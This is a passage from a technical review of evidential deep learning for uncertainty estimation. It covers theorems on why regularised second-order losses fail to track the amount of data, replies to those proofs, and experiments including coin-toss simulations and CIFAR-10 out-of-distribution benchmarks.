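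Theorem 3.4, which covers regularised losses, is weaker. It guarantees only that, for any data-generating process, the prediction differs from the reference for some λ and some input. It does not rule out that a well-chosen λ could work. The proof is still informative because it rewrites the regulariser as a constraint. The value of λ fixes the total uncertainty that the network must assign across the training inputs, so training can only change how that total is distributed.

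### The same problem in regression

The ambiguity of an inner loss is easiest to see in deep evidential regression, where α is a shape parameter, not a concentration parameter. The main loss depends only on the Student-t distribution that the four outputs define. Both settings below have α = 2 and the same γ.

| ν | β | Squared scale | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
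| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Both rows have the same predictive distribution, and therefore the same likelihood loss for every possible observation. Data can determine the sum of the two uncertainties, which is 2 in both rows, but this loss contains no information about how to divide that sum between them.

The regulariser of Amini and colleagues breaks the tie. It is 4 times the prediction error in the first row and 20 times in the second, so it favours a smaller ν. If β changes along with ν to keep the squared scale at 1, the regulariser keeps falling as ν drops below 1 towards 0, and the epistemic share approaches the full 2. Ordinary noise in the data is enough to cause this, because the regulariser applies whenever the prediction differs from the observed value.

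Shen and colleagues report that Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2023) also found a degenerate distribution at the optimum and attributed the method's practical success to the way optimisation proceeds. In an earlier paper, Meinert and Lavin tied ν to the degrees of freedom, 2α, through a fixed constant and left β free. This removes the ambiguity, but the choice of constant then affects how the uncertainty is divided into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

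For counts, however, the parameters are unique. A gamma distribution over the rate of a Poisson distribution yields a negative binomial prediction, and each such prediction corresponds to exactly one gamma distribution. But Jürgens and colleagues note that these parameters are just those of the best-fitting negative binomial. No part of the loss makes the gamma distribution's spread match that of the reference distribution.

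### What the proofs assume

Theorem 5.1 describes a network that has reached the global minimum of its expected loss and can output any Dirichlet distribution for any input. Real networks stop before reaching that minimum, and they use the same weights for similar inputs. The assumption of unlimited flexibility fits the posterior network least well, because the network's class densities must integrate to one and it may therefore be unable to reach the target precision everywhere. Theorem 3.3 likewise assumes a network that can approximate any function. The coin-toss theorems allow any second-order distribution, not just Dirichlet distributions, but they also describe exact minimisers.

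Much of the result holds without infinite data. If no two training inputs are the same, each has one observed label, and the target is 1 + 1/λ for that label and 1 for every other class. A network that fits these targets perfectly again has a precision of K + 1/λ. With infinite data, the evidence is also divided correctly among the classes.

The more important gap concerns inputs unlike the training data. The expected loss averages over the training distribution, so an input with zero probability contributes nothing to it. Training without OOD data therefore leaves the prediction for such an input undetermined. The proofs do not show that the network will be certain there, nor do they give any reason to expect a flat distribution. Adding OOD examples to training constrains the network only on inputs that resemble them.

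The theorems show that an evidential network's uncertainty on familiar inputs doesn't measure how much data it has seen, though the network could still output higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues argue that this makes evidential networks closer to out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. They compare these networks with a 2020 energy-based method, which trains a classifier so that the sum of its exponentiated scores is large for familiar inputs and small for OOD ones. When an evidential network is trained on OOD data, its precision plays the same role, with a target of K + 1/λ for familiar inputs and K for OOD ones.

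### Replies to the proofs

Jürgens and colleagues grant that many applications need only a ranking of inputs. For example, a system that passes its most doubtful cases to a person can use an uncertainty score on any scale. This defence is reasonable for separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, provided that precision is lower on the unfamiliar ones. It is weaker for ranking familiar inputs by how much more data they need, because at the optimum they all have the same precision and mutual information varies only with the class probabilities. In the coin example, mutual information is 0.035 for a coin that always lands heads and 0.040 for a fair one, so it ranks inputs by ambiguity.

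Another reply is to reduce λ as the data set grows. For the coin, λ = 1/N reproduces the counting update exactly. Bengs and colleagues mention a shrinking λ, but object that the designer would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. In a classifier with many different inputs, λ = 1/N would also give every training-like input the precision of N observations, even in sparsely covered regions where only a few examples are relevant. The designer would have to choose a separate λ for each region, which is the problem the network was supposed to solve.

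Ulmer and colleagues favour restoring uncertainty over the weights, as a few evidential methods already do. Shen and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their theorem. The data set enters the survey's double integral only through the posterior over the weights. Once a single set of weights replaces that posterior, nothing in the formula represents the amount of data, so the designer has to supply an artificial target.

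Their own proposal is to train many classifiers on different random subsets of the data and distil their predictions into one evidential network. The spread then comes from disagreement among the classifiers, much as in the reference distribution. They assume that, with more data, the classifiers will come to agree on familiar inputs and continue to disagree on unfamiliar ones. As with other distillation methods, the designer still has to train the whole ensemble.

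Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) accept the proofs but still use the method in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, which models clicks on search results. In their model, the probability of a click is the probability that a user looks at a position times the probability that the item there is attractive, and the model learns a distribution for each factor. They show that their objective has the flaw Bengs and colleagues described. An average of likelihoods can never exceed the highest likelihood, so putting all probability on the best-fitting values is optimal.

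Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis nevertheless defend evidential learning as a useful heuristic, an argument they take from Meinert and colleagues. Many pairs of factors explain the same clicks about equally well, and an entropy regulariser encourages the model to keep several of them. Stopping training early also helps prevent the collapse. This defence is coherent because it drops the proofs' assumption that training reaches a global minimum. But the width of the distributions then depends on λ and on when training stops, so it has no meaning outside that set-up.

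Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, use possibility theory instead. In this theory, a function assigns each hypothesis a plausibility between 0 and 1. The highest plausibility must equal 1, but the values need not add up to any particular total, and complete ignorance means giving every hypothesis a plausibility of 1. Network weights are more plausible the lower their training loss, and a prediction for a given input is as plausible as the most plausible set of weights that produces it. Computing this means maximizing over weights rather than integrating over them. The resulting function gives the evidential network a target that does depend on the whole data set.

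Computing that target exactly is still infeasible, so Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can change its prediction for one training input without affecting its fit to the others. The rest of the data then no longer matter, and the plausibility of a prediction is proportional to the probability it gives to the observed label. In their notation, this corresponds to the evidence of a single observation.

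The derivation gives the loss a clearer justification than earlier losses had, but the simplification again removes the dependence on the amount of data. The target for a training input comes from its own label, regardless of how many similar examples surround it. Ni and colleagues multiply the terms for different labels only when the same input appears with conflicting labels, which is a return to counting labels. Their final loss also includes a λ-weighted penalty on evidence for the wrong classes to keep the predicted function from becoming arbitrarily sharp.

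## What the experiments show

Researchers can check a prediction against its label, but no data set records how uncertain a network should be. Most experiments on evidential networks therefore either use simulated data, where researchers can calculate the correct uncertainty, or test something related, such as whether a network can detect images from another data set.

### The Iris demonstration

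In the survey's own demonstration on the Iris data, Ulmer and colleagues compared the models' predictions by eye on three points. One was in the overlap between two species, one was far from all the data, and the third was in a gap between *Iris setosa* and *Iris versicolor*, close to a single outlying *Iris virginica*. On the third point, the ensemble and the dropout model slightly favoured *setosa*, while the evidential network favoured *versicolor* and left some density for the other two species. The training data contain no flower with those measurements, so nobody can tell which prediction was better.

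The plots illustrate the intended behaviour, but they show only one trained evidential network, whose output far from the data depends partly on its random starting weights. Showing that the flat density is reliable would take many more training runs and points.

### Coin tosses with a known answer

Bengs and colleagues simulated 10 to 100,000 tosses of a fair coin and of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. For each data set, they searched for the second-order distribution that minimises the squared loss with an entropy regulariser. They allowed mixtures of two Dirichlet distributions and averaged the results over ten runs. To measure the spread, they divided the range of probabilities into 1,000 bins and computed the entropy in bits. An entropy of 0 means all the probability lies in one bin, and 9.97 means the distribution is uniform.

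| λ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 7.382 | 6.530 | 4.869 | 3.441 | 1.575 |
| 0.5 | 9.216 | 7.689 | 5.980 | 4.369 | 2.728 |
| 1 | 9.615 | 8.189 | 6.430 | 4.935 | 3.215 |
| 10 | 9.958 | 9.678 | 8.190 | 6.530 | 4.870 |

Without a regulariser, the best distribution is completely certain after only ten tosses, as the first theorem of Bengs and colleagues predicts. They also count the high entropies at large λ as support for their theory, because an entropy of 4.870 after 100,000 tosses is still far from certainty.

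However, the regularised rows do not fit that theory. Their entropy falls steadily as N grows, although the paper concludes that uncertainty does not decrease with more data. The paper defines the regulariser as applying to every toss, so the entropy for λ = 0.1 should be about 9.7 for every N.

The numbers fit a regulariser that applies once per data set. Its weight relative to each toss is then λ/N, so cells with the same λ/N should have the same value. Most do, for example λ = 0.1 with 100 tosses and λ = 10 with 10,000 tosses, which both give 6.530. A direct calculation gives the same values. With one regulariser per data set, the best distribution for a fair coin is close to a normal distribution with variance λ/(2N), whose entropy is 8.19, 6.53 and 4.87 for λ/N of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

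A few cells with small data sets differ. With λ = 0.1 and ten tosses, for example, the entropy is 7.382 instead of 8.19, though it varied widely between runs. A three-class version of the experiment in the paper's appendix shows the same decline, from 10.174 to 1.401 for λ = 10, but the appendix does not explain how the regulariser was weighted.

If this reading is correct, the simulation tested ordinary Bayesian learning, with one prior for the whole data set. With λ = 0.5, the variance is 1/(4N), which is almost exactly what counting the tosses of a fair coin would give. In that case, the regularised rows provide no evidence about losses that add the regulariser for each example. The mathematical argument against those losses does not depend on this table.

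One of the paper's criticisms still holds. With λ = 0.5 and 10,000 tosses, the squared loss gives almost the same entropy for both coins, 4.369 for the fair one and 4.360 for the biased one. Counting would give about 4.37 and 3.17, because the same number of tosses determines an extreme probability more precisely.

### Networks against a reference distribution

Jürgens and colleagues trained networks on a two-class problem with one input feature, x. The probability of the positive class rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.25, then falls back to 0.5 at x = 0.5. The training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, but the evaluation covers 0 to 1, so half of that range is outside the training range. To approximate the reference distribution, they drew 100 new training sets and trained an ordinary classifier on each. The evidential networks had the same architecture apart from an extra output.

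An outer loss scores every possible set of class probabilities before averaging. Without a regulariser, it produced 95% intervals so narrow that they implied almost complete certainty. A regulariser with λ = 0.01 widened the network's intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. This happened with 100, 500 and 1,000 training examples. In theory, the regularised network should approach a Beta distribution with parameters (91, 11) at x = 0.25 for all three sample sizes. That distribution has a 95% interval about 0.12 wide, whereas the reference interval narrows with more data.

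They also measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They tried six values of λ from 0 to 0.5. The distance remained relatively high both inside and outside the training range, and changing λ by orders of magnitude made little difference. This adds to their theorem on regularised losses, which guarantees a mismatch only for some λ. But they tested only one simple curve, and trying six values of λ does not rule out a better value.

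In a second experiment, they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the starting weights. With the unregularised outer loss, the predicted parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the inner loss, which averages the class probabilities first, the parameters varied widely between networks. The epistemic uncertainty from a single unregularised network could therefore take almost any value, depending on its starting weights or the length of training. Regularisation greatly reduced the variation under the inner loss and slowed the growth under the outer loss.

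### What a benchmark can measure

Nobody can draw fresh training sets from the process that produces photographs, so benchmarks on real images use substitute tasks. In OOD detection, researchers train a network on one data set and test whether its uncertainty is higher for images from another. They know which data set each image came from, so they can check the result. In misclassification detection, also called selective classification, they test whether the network's uncertainty is higher when its answer is wrong. This task doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty, because even a classifier with no epistemic uncertainty will often be wrong about an ambiguous input.

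The usual score for both tasks is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For OOD detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has higher reported uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect separation. Suppose a network assigns uncertainties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 to three familiar images, and 0.03 and 0.05 to two OOD images. The OOD image has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

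If the network multiplied all five uncertainties by 1,000, the AUROC would still be 83%, because the score depends only on how the inputs are ranked. It doesn't measure whether the amounts are right. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why evidential networks perform well on such tasks despite the theoretical objections. They suggest that the uncertainty scores may act as estimates of how densely the training data cover a region of the network's internal representation, though they say this needs more research.

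### The survey's verdict in 2023

Ulmer and colleagues concluded that the posterior network and the natural posterior network gave the best accuracy and uncertainty estimates for image classification. Where a normalizing flow would require too much computation, they recommended a prior network with a simple entropy regulariser or one based on a learning-theory bound on the classifier's error. In regression, the natural posterior network matched or outperformed deep evidential regression, ensembles and dropout. On count data, ensembles and deep evidential regression made more accurate predictions than the natural posterior network, but their uncertainty was less useful on out-of-distribution inputs.

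Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen based this ranking on their judgement of separate experiments rather than on one controlled comparison. They warned that evaluation methods and data sets vary so much between papers that fair comparison is difficult. They also noted that ensembles remained the state of the art on many uncertainty benchmarks.

The survey also reports a study by Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) of adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to mislead a network. These inputs worsened OOD detection across a family of evidential models, including both prior networks trained with OOD data and posterior networks that estimate densities. Three of the study's five authors had designed the original posterior network.

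Ulmer and colleagues speculate that an evidential network can at best detect that familiar features are missing, not that new ones are present. If that is right, an attacker could make an unfamiliar image pass as familiar by adding features the network learned in training. An ordinary OOD benchmark would not reveal this weakness, because it uses images from fixed data sets without adversarial changes.

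### More data and smaller regularisers

Shen and colleagues tested how the reported uncertainty responds to the amount of training data. They trained the reverse-KL prior network, Belief Matching, the posterior network and the natural posterior network on progressively larger samples of real images. Test accuracy rose, but the average mutual information on the test set stayed almost constant, so the failure that the theorems predict also occurs in networks that people train in practice.

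More data need not produce more evidence in the posterior network, even though its formula multiplies each density by the number of training examples in the class. The loss still favours a fixed precision, and the encoder and flow can offset a larger count by assigning lower densities to familiar inputs.

Reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, as the theory predicts, and so did OOD detection. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Shen and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and smaller values always gave a better average AUROC. For an image that clearly belongs to one class, λ = 0.1 gives a target precision of 20 and a probability of only 0.55 for the correct class. With λ = 0.0001, the target precision is 10,010 and the probability is 0.999, so the target for a familiar image is much further from a flat prediction.

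But it also makes the evidence implausible as a count, because the target corresponds to 10,000 observations of the correct class and the training set contains only about 4,000 images per class. Tuning λ for OOD detection improves how the network ranks inputs by uncertainty, but it doesn't make the amount of uncertainty more meaningful.

To test whether the evidential loss matters, they replaced it with a simple squared error between the logarithms of the predicted and target parameters. OOD detection on real images was comparable, as was the detection of ambiguous inputs. These results are their experimental evidence for calling the networks OOD detectors, because they show that a loss without the Dirichlet derivation can do the same job if it teaches the network to output large parameters for familiar inputs.

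### When extra components help

In a toy problem with three clusters of points in the plane, the prior network trained with OOD data and the two density-based networks could distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them, but Belief Matching, which uses neither OOD data nor a density model, could not.

On images, neither OOD training nor density estimation gave a clear advantage. To find out why, Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network whose encoder compressed each image to two numbers, so they could plot the result. As intended, the flow assigned high uncertainty to empty parts of the plane. But the encoder placed OOD images in the same regions as familiar ones, the failure the survey had warned about. Two numbers is an extreme compression, so the plot shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens in larger encoders.

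The prior network was sensitive to a different design choice, batch normalisation. Many image classifiers use this technique to rescale a layer's activations with statistics from the current group of training examples. Removing it improved the prior network's OOD detection. Shen and colleagues attribute the conflicting published results for prior networks to such differences in architecture, an example of the comparison problem that the survey describes.

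### Comparing the methods on one benchmark

Shen and colleagues also compared the methods under the same conditions. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested OOD detection on photographs of house numbers, images of clothing, a subset of ImageNet, and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They ranked the images by either mutual information or the entropy of the predicted Dirichlet distribution, and averaged each score over five runs. The table gives the mean AUROC over the four OOD sets.

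| Method | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, Dirichlet entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap distillation | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| Belief Matching | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| Ensemble distillation | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Sensoy and colleagues' method | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Posterior network | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Dropout distillation | 87.8% | 91.1% |
| Reverse-KL prior network | 76.0% | 79.8% |
| Natural posterior network | 20.0% | 63.0% |

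Several methods trained without OOD images scored above 90%. The theorems don't settle this case, but in practice these networks usually assign higher uncertainty to OOD images. The reverse-KL prior network scored lower, even though it was trained with CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, as its OOD data.

The ranking differs sharply from the survey's assessment. Belief Matching outperformed the posterior network, and the natural posterior network scored 20%, worse than chance, when mutual information was the measure of uncertainty. It usually assigned higher uncertainty to familiar images than to unfamiliar ones. With entropy as the measure, its score rose to 63%, so the choice of measure alone can reverse the conclusion. The 20% score may reflect difficulty in reproducing the method as much as a flaw in its design, so it does not support a general conclusion about the natural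 posterior network.

### The bootstrap model and its cost

Shen and colleagues proposed bootstrap distillation, which distills classifiers trained on random subsets of the data. It required them to first train 100 classifiers, each on 80% of the training data. They tried between 5 and 100 classifiers and found that using more improved OOD detection, particularly on CIFAR-100. They report that the distillation methods, especially bootstrap and ensemble distillation, had a larger advantage on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. These methods also did well at detecting misclassified images.

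The bootstrap model's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell as training data increased, unlike those of the other networks tested. This is the right direction, but it does not establish that the amounts are correct. The model's classifiers are trained on random 80% subsets of the data. Any two subsets share most of their examples, so the classifiers tend to agree more than classifiers trained on entirely new data would. For a simple average, the standard deviation across 80% subsets is half that across fresh data sets of the original size. Random starting weights add variation in neural networks, but the two effects need not cancel out.

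On CIFAR-10, the bootstrap model has almost the same AUROC as Belief Matching, which trains a single network. Belief Matching scored slightly higher on house numbers and corrupted images, and the bootstrap model scored slightly higher on the other two sets. Someone who only needs to flag unfamiliar images would gain little here from training 100 classifiers. The two methods' uncertainty responds differently to more data, but AUROC does not measure this.
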